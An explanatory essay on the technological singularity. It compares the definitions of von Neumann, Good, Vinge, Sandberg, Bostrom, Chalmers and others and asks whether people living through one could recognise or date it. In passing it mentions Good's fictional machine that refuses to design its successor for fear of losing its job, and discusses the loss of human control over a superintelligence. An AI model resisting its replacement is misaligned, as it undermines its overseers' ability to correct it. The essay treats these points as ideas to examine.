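# The technological singularity: what the term means and whether people living through one could recognise it

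## Where the term comes from and what recognising a singularity would involve

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transformation of human affairs by technology. In most versions it begins when machines, or people enhanced by machines, become more intelligent than any human before them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a wide audience. In 1982 the roboticist Hans Moravec told Vinge that he agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec said that the people taking part would find the transition smooth and intelligible, and that he intended to be one of them.

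Vinge told this story himself, twenty-six years after the event, in an interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024). It raises the possibility that somebody could live through the largest change in human history, understand each step, and never reach a moment that seemed to need a special name. Whether that could happen depends partly on what "singularity" means, and the people who shaped the idea meant different things by it.

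### Von Neumann's remark

The term first appears in a conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam (1958) recalled it in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article he wrote for the American Mathematical Society after his friend died in February 1957. They had discussed accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which Ulam wrote seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue.

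This is thin evidence for so famous a remark. Ulam gave it one sentence, with no date or quotation marks, although he had quoted von Neumann directly in the sentence before. He did not say which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) include the draft that Ulam sent to Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Institute for Advanced Study, on 30 December 1957, with a warning that he had written it in haste. That draft already contains the sentence in its final wording, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word of the article.

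The remark closes a paragraph about von Neumann's fear that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and turn its attention to quite different things. Both men also knew the technical sense of the phrase. In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so that it has no limit there, not even an infinite one. A page later, Ulam described von Neumann's way of forecasting history as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known, and a singularity can block it. The two phrases fit together, but Ulam did not connect them, and the word may have been only casual talk between mathematicians.

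Von Neumann's own essay for the magazine Fortune, *Can we survive technology?* (1955), gives more detail. He argued that the industrial revolution had always depended on having room to spread. It supplied cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, but human reaction times and habits fixed how long most things took. So people mostly used faster technology to do larger things in the same time, over wider areas and in bigger political and economic units. That could continue only until the units reached the size of the earth, and he thought they nearly had. He expected the resulting crisis to go beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and wrote that "nobody can say" when or how it would end.

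That argument involves only familiar kinds of technology, operated by humans, and doesn't depend on a new kind of mind. The link between the essay and the remark, which was made in conversation, is an inference, but both describe accelerating progress, a limit, and an outcome that can't be foreseen.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of an ultraintelligent machine came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who finished a first draft of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) in April 1963. He defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the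 first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Later writers mostly use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far more capable than any human in nearly every field, a slightly weaker requirement than Good's "all". In current usage, an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which intelligent systems build more intelligent successors, each in less time than the last. The acceleration is an addition to Good's inference that one machine would lead to a better one, which includes no rate and so by itself is compatible with a century between generations.

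B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since there was an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but replied that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. The factor of two is a guess, and Good's step from human-level machines to superhuman ones depends heavily on it.

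Good also mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He didn't think this was a great obstacle, since the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment until it had changed "out of all recognition". In that case no successor would ever be switched on, and an onlooker would see only small changes to the same machine from one day to the next.

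### Vinge's singularity

Vinge combined the word with the mechanism. He first used the term on the 1982 panel at Carnegie Mellon where he met Moravec, then in an opinion piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine. Vinge calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, and it is the earliest use listed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He saw a symptom in his own profession, where a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

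Vinge (1993) gave the fuller statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and named four ways to reach it: superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He also made a claim about the rate of change, which Good's inference lacked, and supported it with an analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such trials faster still would be ahead of humans by a comparable margin,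 and would create even more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. At his figure of a million to one, it would live through a year in about 32 seconds of outside time. A "strongly superhuman" mind is better in kind, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely how. As an example, he doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. A patient human could in principle go through the records of a fast mind and understand each step, years late, but might never understand those of a strongly superhuman mind, however long they spent.

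Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence, but he thought von Neumann was still talking about normal progress. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. He put the comparison more generously in a 2001 interview with the magazine Locus, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. He said he and von Neumann agreed that the situation would become unknowable but differed over the cause, which for him was technology creating something smarter than a human. In 2008 he told Orban that without smarter-than-human minds, progress too fast for people to understand probably would not happen.

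Two imaginary cases show how von Neumann's description of a singularity differs from Vinge's. In the first case, inventions arrive too fast for any parliament, firm or family to adjust to them, but every inventor is still an ordinary human being. This fits only von Neumann's description. Vinge forecast that a world without superhuman minds would have "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which he did not count as a singularity. In the second case, a laboratory has a machine that can outthink everyone alive, but life outside carries on as usual for some months. The superhuman intelligence that Vinge considered essential exists, but human affairs continue much as von Neumann knew them. Somebody who watched only the pace of daily life would not notice the machine, though they would notice the flood of inventions in the first case.

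The name has also caused trouble because it suggests a quantity rising to infinity. In a 1998 reply to a group of commentators, Vinge wrote that his version did not imply that anything becomes infinite, and he called that suggestion probably the greatest weakness of the label. He liked the mathematical word for its idea of a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He also wanted to convey a prediction horizon, the point in the future beyond which a given observer can no longer form useful expectations. Both ideas make the singularity depend on who is doing the modelling. An observer with a better model might pass the same place and find no break in it, which is close to what Moravec had told Vinge in 1982.

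### Predicting, recognising and dating

The question of whether people would know that a singularity was happening combines three tasks: predicting it, recognising it while it is happening, and dating it afterwards. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

In a passage that Vinge quotes, for example, Good judged it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his definition still applies, and a person faced with such a machine tomorrow could check it against his wording. People could also predict the singularity for decades and then fail to recognise it when it happened. Vinge expected talk of the singularity to become commonplace as it approached, yet thought the event might still be a great surprise, even to the researchers who set it off. He imagined them protesting that they had only been tweaking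 some parameters.

Predicting that the singularity will come is different from predicting what life will be like after it. Vinge was fairly confident that it would come. This is consistent with his talk of walls and impenetrable centres, which concerned what would follow.

To recognise a singularity, people would need a criterion they could apply with the evidence they have at the time, and none of the early statements provides a convenient one. Applying Good's definition strictly would mean comparing the machine with the cleverest humans at every intellectual activity. Vinge's test, the discarding of models, is hard to apply because a model that has failed for good looks at first like one with an ordinary error, and people will try to repair it before they discard it. Von Neumann's version requires identifying when human affairs stopped continuing "as we know them", which is difficult because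 what people know keeps changing along with those affairs.

Recognising a change is also different from following it, which means understanding its parts about as fast as they arrive. Vinge's example is intelligence amplification, his name for reaching superhuman ability through better networks and interfaces between people and computers. He argued that every improvement in people's access to information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence, but that the developers mostly do not recognise it as one. They still follow their own work perfectly well. Someone else might know for certain that machines had taken over invention but be unable to explain any of their inventions.

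Dating the start of a singularity could be difficult even in hindsight. Von Neumann, writing about a crisis he was still living through, said it was developing visibly in the 1940s but that some phases went back to 1914. Choosing a starting year from that span of a quarter of a century or more means deciding which phase counts. Hindsight can also make an outcome seem more predictable than it was. Vinge remarked in 1998 that if no singularity had come by 2050, most analysts would say it had been obvious all along that none could. There may also be nobody left to date a singularity, since Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes.

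### Two observers

Moravec and Vinge were picturing different people. Moravec had in mind an enhanced participant, a person or machine whose abilities grow along with the transition. He expected to be one himself and, by Vinge's account, said "I intend to ride that curve". Good had already predicted that until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would probably come from people and computers working very closely together. He wanted the machine to have a good command of language so that it could later teach its instructor rapidly. By 1993 Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought it very likely that amplifying human minds was a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than building artificial minds from scratch. If so, there would be enhanced participants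 from the start. In 2008 he conceded that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot for people who became smarter along the way.

The other observer is the unenhanced bystander, a person with ordinary human abilities during the transition. Vinge usually compared such people to animals, and he told Orban that a goldfish could not understand the interview they were having. The comparison is a strong argument that a bystander could not follow the transition, but a weaker argument that they could not recognise it. Unlike a goldfish, which has no notion of a conversation, a human bystander has the notion of a superior intelligence and may well have read Good on the subject. That might be enough to identify the event without understanding much of its results.

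People might see a singularity happen and still not recognise it. In 1998, Vinge raised the possibility that they would mistake the new intelligence for another force of nature. A scenario in his 1993 paper could lead to a subtler mistake. In the best outcome humans could ask for, some people improve themselves and become their own successors, while others, whom Vinge calls the "stay-behinds", remain as they were. The kindest treatment he could imagine for the stay-behinds might include the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". A stay-behind in that position could watch the whole transition and sincerely describe it as an improvement in their servants.

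## The competing definitions and the date each one gives

Writers after Vinge kept adding meanings to the word. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found nine in the literature and noted that Vinge's 1993 paper alone uses several of them. He wanted to separate ideas that people tend to conflate because they expect them all to come true at about the same time, which may not happen. If machines outthink people in one decade and economic growth accelerates sharply in the next, people who agree on every fact can still disagree about when the singularity happened, or whether it has happened at all.

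### Nine meanings

Sandberg thought that the main uses of the word fall under accelerating change, a prediction horizon, or an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

Accelerating change means that technology grows exponentially (with a constant doubling time) or faster, and that the economy and society change along with it. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of this meaning. Sandberg lists self-improving technology separately, but the two are closely related, because better technology lets people develop the next technology sooner. This doesn't require an intelligent machine. The blog post *machine learning futures 6* (2016) defines a technological singularity as the point where a technology exceeds human capabilities by improving itself. By this definition, machine tools passed that point long ago, since people use them to make tools more precise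 than any made by hand.

Sandberg attributes the prediction-horizon meaning to Vinge and says that either rapid change or superhuman minds could create the horizon. This meaning is the only one of the nine that includes an observer in its definition.

The intelligence-explosion group combines two meanings, Good's feedback loop and the emergence of superintelligence by any route. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation devoted to the subject, used "singularity" to mean the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence and did not mention a loop.

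Sandberg describes a model, which he credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which superintelligence arrives without a feedback loop or acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows by the same amount every year, as Y(t) = a + bt. People are poor at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own, so the machines' apparent intelligence might follow something like an exponential curve, e^(a+bt). An onlooker would see little change for years, then an apparent explosion as the machines crossed the fairly narrow human range.

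One of the four remaining meanings is a phase transition, in which life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular bodies. The next such shift might merge humanity into a kind of superorganism, or replace it with artificial minds. Sandberg concedes that this transition is undefined without a detailed model of the parts, and people have dated it very differently. In the 1998 email debate about Vinge's idea (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Damien Sullivan argued that it had already happened. He wrote that language, money, writing and law let companies make things that no one person fully understands, such as the Boeing 747. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had placed a similar version centuries in the past.

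A complexity disaster happens when growing interconnection makes a society both more productive and less stable, until a crisis forces it to work differently. An inflexion point is where growth on an S-shaped curve stops accelerating and starts to slow. Infinite progress means that the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time. Sandberg thought few people, if any, considered this plausible. His possible exception is the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted that a collapsing universe would contain an infinite amount of information at its final moment, though even then its inhabitants would never reach that moment in any finite stretch of their own experience.

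People who share one of these meanings can still picture different events. Sandberg adds that a singularity might be local, with one machine or small group racing ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing. It might run at the speed of computers, of hardware development, of human lives or of history. Writers also disagree over whether a single moment or a long process is what matters. A laboratory's records may give the date of a local event, but people outside might not learn it for months. Since a global process has a beginning and an end, giving it a single date is partly a matter of choosing which point to count.

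### Bostrom's unanswered question

The economist Robin Hanson organized the 1998 debate to try to deal with this confusion. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one idea critically. So he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version in particular. Thirteen did, and two weeks of open discussion followed.

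The philosopher Nick Bostrom was one of them. In his comment, which Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later reprinted, he separated three claims:

- **Verticality:** technological development becomes extremely fast.
- **Superintelligence:** somebody creates a superhuman intellect. Bostrom (1997) had counted wisdom and social skills, as well as scientific creativity, among the fields in which it must clearly beat the best human minds.
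- **Unpredictability:** beyond some point, people cannot know what the future will be like. This is stronger than admitting that they don't know yet.

Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three claims, but couldn't tell which of them belonged to the definition. If verticality and superintelligence turn out to be true but unpredictability fails, it is unclear whether there was no singularity or there was one whose nature Vinge had misunderstood. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would not talk past each other.

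Moravec had already raised this question in 1982. He expected superhuman minds and rapid change, and expected to understand them. If unpredictability is part of the definition, Moravec was denying that he would go through a singularity. Otherwise, he was only disputing a forecast about what one would be like. Bostrom regretted that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature.

He gave superintelligence more weight than the speed of progress. He thought advanced nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress but no singularity, because people would still need years to design complex machines. He thought superintelligence might bring one even without nanotechnology.

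In his reply, which Finney and colleagues also preserve, Vinge reduced his position to two points: it was plausible that superhuman intelligence could be created if technical progress continued, and its existence would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also considered it plausible that the change would look vertical compared with the human era, but he did not include this in the two points.

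This answers about half of Bostrom's question. "Less understandable" is a matter of degree and much weaker than unpredictability, so a future that people could partly foresee would still qualify. Vinge did not say whether a superhuman mind whose work everyone understood would also count. However, the dates he gave were for the creation of a superhuman mind. In his 1993 paper, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

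### Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Chalmers

In 2007 Yudkowsky sorted believers in the singularity into three schools. The accelerating-change school follows Kurzweil, the event-horizon school follows Vinge, and the intelligence-explosion school follows Good. The *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to the subject for general readers, summarises all three.

Bostrom's list separates things that might happen, while Yudkowsky's similar list separates reasons for expecting them. Bostrom's "verticality", for example, refers only to speed. Yudkowsky's accelerating-change school attributes that speed to a trend already under way, which people can extend to forecast when particular technologies will arrive. Kurzweil did so and arrived at 2045. The event-horizon school has little reason to trust the same trend past the first superhuman mind, because human brains produced all the progress before that point. The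 schools can therefore agree that something enormous is coming but disagree about whether anyone can date it. People also mix the schools, as one commenter on the *FAI FAQ draft* pointed out. Kurzweil gives AI a large part in his singularity, and some of his remarks on prediction are close to Vinge's.

According to the draft, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) suggests that people may one day be unable to keep pace with technology unless they merge with machines to become more intelligent. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, instead describes his singularity as the point where the rate of progress, treated as a mathematical function, breaks down. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. *Machines of Loving Grace* also reports that Kurzweil bases his case on an exponential trend, but an exponential curve never breaks down. The point where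 unaided people can no longer keep up is a better candidate for fixing the date, but the curve doesn't determine that point, and it differs from person to person.

In *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on an earlier article, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity as an intelligence explosion that rapidly reaches superintelligence. His argument has three stages: AI, which is human-level artificial intelligence; AI+, which is anything above that; and AI++, which is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He expects AI within centuries and each further stage within decades of the one before, unless something such as a catastrophe or a lack of interest prevents it.

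Chalmers therefore excludes cases that the Singularity Institute would include. Most of the science fiction in one commentary was only about greater-than-human intelligence, which he says "falls short of a full singularity". He also found less of the recursive loop in Vinge's fiction than one might expect.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument on the grounds that ever smaller improvements would approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had ruled this out by requiring each generation to exceed the last by at least some fixed amount, δ. Recognising the event would therefore take several generations, because observers who had seen only one machine design a better one could not tell whether the gains were holding up or shrinking.

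### One history, several dates

The definitions can give dates that are years apart, as an invented history shows. In year 0, machines surpass the best human researchers. From year 2, the machines' own research lets each generation produce the next one faster. In year 4, ordinary people lose track of what is happening. In year 8, world output doubles within a single year. In year 20, growth starts to slow.

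| Definition | Condition that must hold | What people would observe | Who would observe it | Could they know the date at the time? | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving technology | Better tools speed up the making of better tools | New tools outdo the ones that made them | Engineers and historians | Only roughly | Long before 0 |
| Superintelligence | A machine is much smarter than the best people in practically every field | It beats experts in tests and in real work | Its developers first | Yes, if they agree on the tests | 0 at the earliest |
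| Intelligence explosion | Each generation of machines builds a more intelligent one | Large gains that keep coming, at shorter intervals | The developers | A few generations late | 2 |
| Progress beyond unaided people (Kurzweil) | Nobody can keep up without enhancement | Unenhanced people fall behind and enhanced people do not | Unenhanced bystanders | Roughly, and each has a different date | 4 |
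| Prediction horizon | Useful forecasting becomes impossible | Forecasts fail and nobody can repair them | Forecasters | No, since a failure shows only afterwards | About 4 for bystanders |
| Verticality | Technological development becomes extremely fast | Output doubles within a year | Anyone with the statistics | Yes, if they chose the threshold beforehand | 8 |
| Inflexion point | Acceleration gives way to slowing | Yearly gains stop rising | Statisticians | No, since a pause looks the same at first | 20 |

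People in year 5 could agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the singularity has happened, because they define it differently. The developers could date it to year 0 or year 2. Their neighbours might say it happened last year, when they could no longer follow the news. An economist waiting for output to take off could say it hasn't happened, and a historian could say it happened before any of them were born.

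Each date also depends on how the definition is interpreted. Machines that surpass the best researchers in year 0 may not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes wisdom and social skills. If they excel at chemistry but negotiate badly, superintelligence arrives later, perhaps after the intelligence explosion has begun.

On Chalmers's definition, the singularity starts in year 2, but people could only confirm that afterwards. If the machines' improvements had dwindled away in year 3, there would have been no singularity, even though year 2 would have looked exactly the same. The developers might well suspect in year 2 that a loop had begun, but they could not yet tell it from a run of good results.

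The year 4 entry for the prediction horizon is an estimate, because losing track of events is different from being unable to forecast them. Someone who has no idea how the machines work might still predict correctly that energy will get cheaper. The estimate assumes that most people who can't follow the research can't foresee its results either. If Moravec were enhanced, as he hoped to be, he might follow events throughout and keep making good forecasts, and the prediction horizon would then have no date for him.

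The threshold in year 8 is arbitrary, and some people would consider it too low. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) reports Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years for hunter-gatherers, 909 years for farmers and 6.3 years for industrial society. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 140 times faster again. Going from 6.3 years to one year would make it only about six times faster. Another change as large as the earlier ones would cut the doubling time to about two weeks, so anyone who requires a transformation on the scale of farming would say it had not yet happened in year 8.

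The slowdown in year 20 also depends on the measure. Sandberg gives the standard S-shaped curve as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the amount of knowledge, K is the most anyone could know and r sets the pace. The yearly gain in knowledge peaks when X reaches half of K, but the percentage growth rate, r(K − X), falls from the start. Two statisticians with the same figures could therefore disagree about when the slowdown began, and neither could locate the halfway mark without knowing K.

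The disagreement is easy to see when the stages are several years apart. If they all came within a month, the choice of definition would hardly affect the date, and using the single word "singularity" for all of them would do less harm. In 1998, Vinge thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, which may be partly why he felt little need to separate the stages.

### Whether to keep the word

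Hanson tried to establish what Vinge meant by "singularity" and gave up in exasperation. "O.K. Uncle," he wrote in answer to Vinge's two points. He had assumed that Vinge had a concept specific enough to debate, but now concluded that Vinge only meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon the changes would come and how fast they would be, but Hanson complained that these were not part of the concept and that Vinge would not defend them.

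The complaint is fair about the speed of the changes but less so about the definition. "Superhuman intelligence exists" is a definite condition, first met in the invented history in year 0 or soon after. But Hanson wanted to examine the claims about what would come next, and Vinge's two points contain no claim about pace that he could test.

The wider debate supports Hanson better than Vinge's reply does. A few days after Sullivan placed the singularity in the past, Michael Lorrey (1998) argued in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* that nobody would ever reach it. He treated it as the horizon of a person's vision of the future. As people approach it, they become more intelligent and see further, so the horizon recedes, but they still think of themselves as ordinary humans. He added that, from the standpoint of some people then alive, his own internet-using circle was probably already beyond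 the singularity. An argument about whether people would notice the singularity cannot get far when the word can refer to something centuries old, something decades away or something that will never arrive.

By 2014 Bostrom had replaced the word "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence". He complained that people had used it in many different senses and that it had acquired an almost millenarian air of techno-utopianism. Muehlhauser (2012) had been more cautious, and began a survey of the arguments by explaining which popular claims about the singularity it would not defend. Sandberg adds that the word's suggestion of infinity, which had already bothered Vinge, leads some people to dismiss the idea as unphysical.

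In a comment that Brin and colleagues reprinted, Alexander Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because it implied a reference to an observer and allowed for many points of entry. The term didn't catch on, but it would suit the invented history well, since bystanders and participants could have their own dates without contradicting each other.

There are still reasons to keep the word "singularity". Chalmers writes that he was first fascinated by the idea of all human history converging on a single point, which he had taken to be crucial to the singularity, and that he was a little disappointed to see that idea recede. "Intelligence explosion" does not express it. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* connects the word to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who described singular points at which a tiny cause decides a great outcome, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside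 or a spark that sets a forest alight. Maxwell wrote that prediction becomes impossible at such points. On that reading, the most important date in the invented history might fall before year 0, while people could still influence the outcome.

"Intelligence explosion" is also too narrow for some purposes. It describes what the machines are doing from year 2 onwards, but it fits the bystanders' experience in year 4 less well, and it does not cover Sandberg's steady climb past human ability, which involves no loop. Writers who discuss all of these together need a looser word, provided they say which one they mean each time.

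The term "singularity" can be used precisely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad follows the editors of a 2012 essay collection in giving any singularity hypothesis three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he argues against, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines, and after the discontinuity humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with those machines. This definition is stricter than most of those in the table. None of the five events in the invented history would satisfy it on its own, because none of them determines who is in control.

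Thorstad also points out that "accelerating" can mean either that a quantity grows by a larger amount each year or, more strictly, that its percentage growth rate rises. Exponential growth, such as doubling every two years, counts as accelerating only in the first sense, because its percentage rate stays the same. Two people could therefore accept Thorstad's three parts, look at the same steady doubling, and disagree about whether the condition on growth had been met.

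Recent usage remains divided. *Machines of Loving Grace* still explains the singularity to general readers through the rate of progress. Forethought's 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses Bostrom's preferred term but also describes the consequences as a rate. It says that AI that can substitute for human researchers would drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The date is still ambiguous under this description, because the substitution and the century of progress could begin years apart. In the invented history, machines can replace researchers from year 0, but people could not confirm that a century of progress had followed until as late as year 10, and only if they agreed on how much progress a century normally contains.

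## The argument that a singularity people can follow is not one

To recognise a singularity, somebody has to notice that events meet the chosen definition. Moravec's objection to the word "singularity" suggests that nobody could notice this under some definitions.

Vinge told Orban that Moravec already knew the ideas when he and Vinge met in 1982. By Vinge's account, Moravec objected to the word "singularity" because the transition would be "a nice, smooth one" for a participant, and it would be "quite clear to me what's going on" as he rode the curve.

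Orban replied that people can adapt only so fast, so faster change would be harder to keep up with. Vinge agreed that his discomfort came from the speed. It unsettled him that one part of society might absorb immense changes and move away from the rest, although he expected the people who were getting smarter to be more benign than most elites of the past.

Moravec objected to what the word "singularity" implied for people like himself. He did not object to the mathematics, since he later worked out growth models that contain a singularity in the mathematical sense, as Sandberg records. Nor did he suppose that everyone would keep up with the accelerating change. In 1998 Vinge mentioned a scenario of Moravec's in which old-style humans keep the earth while ruthless competition prevails everywhere else.

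Adding the people who stay behind turns his remark into a general argument:

1. A singularity is, by definition, beyond the understanding of the people who live through it.
2. People who keep up with the changes understand them, so for those people there is no singularity.
3. People who fall behind lack the concepts they would need to identify what is happening.
4. Everyone either keeps up or falls behind, so nobody ever recognises a singularity.

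This argument is partly a verbal trick. Exactly where it fails still matters, because its second step is roughly what Moravec believed and its third is close to what Vinge's comparison of humans with goldfish implies.

### What "beyond understanding" could mean

The argument's first step is true only if the definition of a singularity includes incomprehension. In the 1998 debate, a participant who signed himself den Otter replied to Lorrey with a definition that leaves it out. He wrote that if the singularity begins when superintelligence emerges, it will be a real event at a fixed time, perhaps thirty years away, and he thought this definition more useful. Under it, Moravec could keep up with the change, understand everything and still report that a singularity had begun on a particular day.

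The argument is harder for Vinge to answer, because incomprehension was a large part of what he meant by "singularity". In 1993 he wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", so that even an interplanetary empire now seemed to belong to the post-human era.

Vinge's novelists were trying to imagine a change before it happened, whereas Moravec meant understanding it from the inside. A change can be unimaginable beforehand, impossible to follow while it happens, or inexplicable even afterwards, and these don't always go together. A July 1998 post on the same mailing list compares someone facing a much faster mind to an 8086, an early personal-computer processor, trying to break codes that a far more advanced chip changes every day. The old processor eventually breaks each code, but by then the code is out of date, so everything can be explained, but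 too late to follow it as it happens.

If "beyond understanding" only means unimaginable beforehand, the second step of the argument fails. A novelist who gives up trying to imagine life in thirty years may understand that life perfectly well once it arrives. The novelist has then kept up and still lived through a singularity in this sense. The same person could therefore run into Vinge's wall when trying to imagine the future and experience Moravec's smooth ride thirty years later.

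### The invention of the wheel

Another problem with defining a singularity as something unimaginable beforehand is that a great many inventions qualify. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by rational methods what people will only come to know later. Anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full today would already have made it. So nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on future knowledge.

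In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point with a conversation in the Old Stone Age. One speaker predicts that someone will invent the wheel within the next ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first speaker struggles to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it in the next ten years.

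Until someone thought of them, the wheel, writing and calculus were as unimaginable as anything beyond Vinge's wall. The July 1998 post raises a similar difficulty, that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898 and people in 1898 did no better with 1998. Its author thought that Vinge must be worried about something more serious, an inability to imagine the possibilities at all, and remarked that Benjamin Franklin had already thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead for later revival. But the wheel meets this stronger condition too, since MacIntyre's example is about having the idea in the first place.

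The wheel was easy to understand once somebody had explained it. MacIntyre himself said that an unpredictable discovery need not be inexplicable. To distinguish the singularity from the wheel, a definition must therefore require that people cannot follow the change, or cannot understand it even when someone explains it.

Popper's argument rules out only forecasts of a discovery's content. People may still be able to forecast that there will be a discovery, or what it will be good for. MacIntyre's two friends could sensibly have predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. But the argument applies to every mind that learns. An enhanced Moravec could not know next year's discoveries this year, so he would always have something unimaginable ahead of him, however well he understood the present.

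### What people could still predict

Vinge's word "unknowable" suggested more than Popper's ordinary kind of ignorance, and several of the 1998 commentators objected to it. Bostrom said the most about the damage it did, and called unpredictability a "mental block" in the comment that Brin and colleagues reprinted. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't anticipate the consequences of their actions.

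He then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also said that if several independent agents competed, forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. His most ambitious suggestion, which he called the track hypothesis, was that a superintelligence would have its makers' values and enough power to make the world conform to them. If so, forecasters could list the fairly small number of values that influential people were likely to hold at the time, and work out what kind of world each would lead to.

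Bostrom acknowledged that the track hypothesis depends on the makers not making a serious mistake. This is a large exception, because if they can't reliably give a machine the values they intend, the list of possible worlds is no longer short. He also admitted that knowing a superintelligence's goal might not tell people much. If the goal were to maximise pleasure, they might be unable to calculate which arrangement of matter would do it, or to imagine what living there would be like. He allowed that posthumans could, in that last sense, be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, but he thought people could still predict much of what posthumans would do.

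The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and argued that a prediction needs only a reason to consider some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence showed that he very probably would. For the world after the singularity, Nielsen suggested starting with the limits set by physics, which would also apply to a superintelligence. Faster-than-light signals would make it possible to send messages into the past, which physicists have good reason to think can't happen. In 1982, two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s.

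These examples refute the claim that nothing is predictable, but they wouldn't help anyone decide where to live or what to study. Nielsen conceded that such constraints were perhaps not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. Vinge partly accepted the criticism. He had once suggested that a post-singularity world might achieve any goal that a human could state and objectively measure, and he granted that Nielsen had found clear but unattainable goals.

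Vinge also separated a mild form of his claim from a strong one. The mild form, which he still considered very credible, was that superhuman intelligence would make progress less understandable. The strong form was that superhumans would be unknowable, and he supported it only with intuition. The numbered argument needs something like the strong form, because people who partly understand a transition may understand enough to recognise it.

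### Goldfish and general language

Hanson attacked the strong form, writing that the goldfish comparison assumes that minds lie along a single line of intelligence and that none can understand a mind much further along. He thought this ignored what the sciences of mind had found. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between very restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Humans became general when they acquired language. Hanson thought a goldfish can't understand people mainly because it seems incapable of understanding anything in the abstract, however simple.

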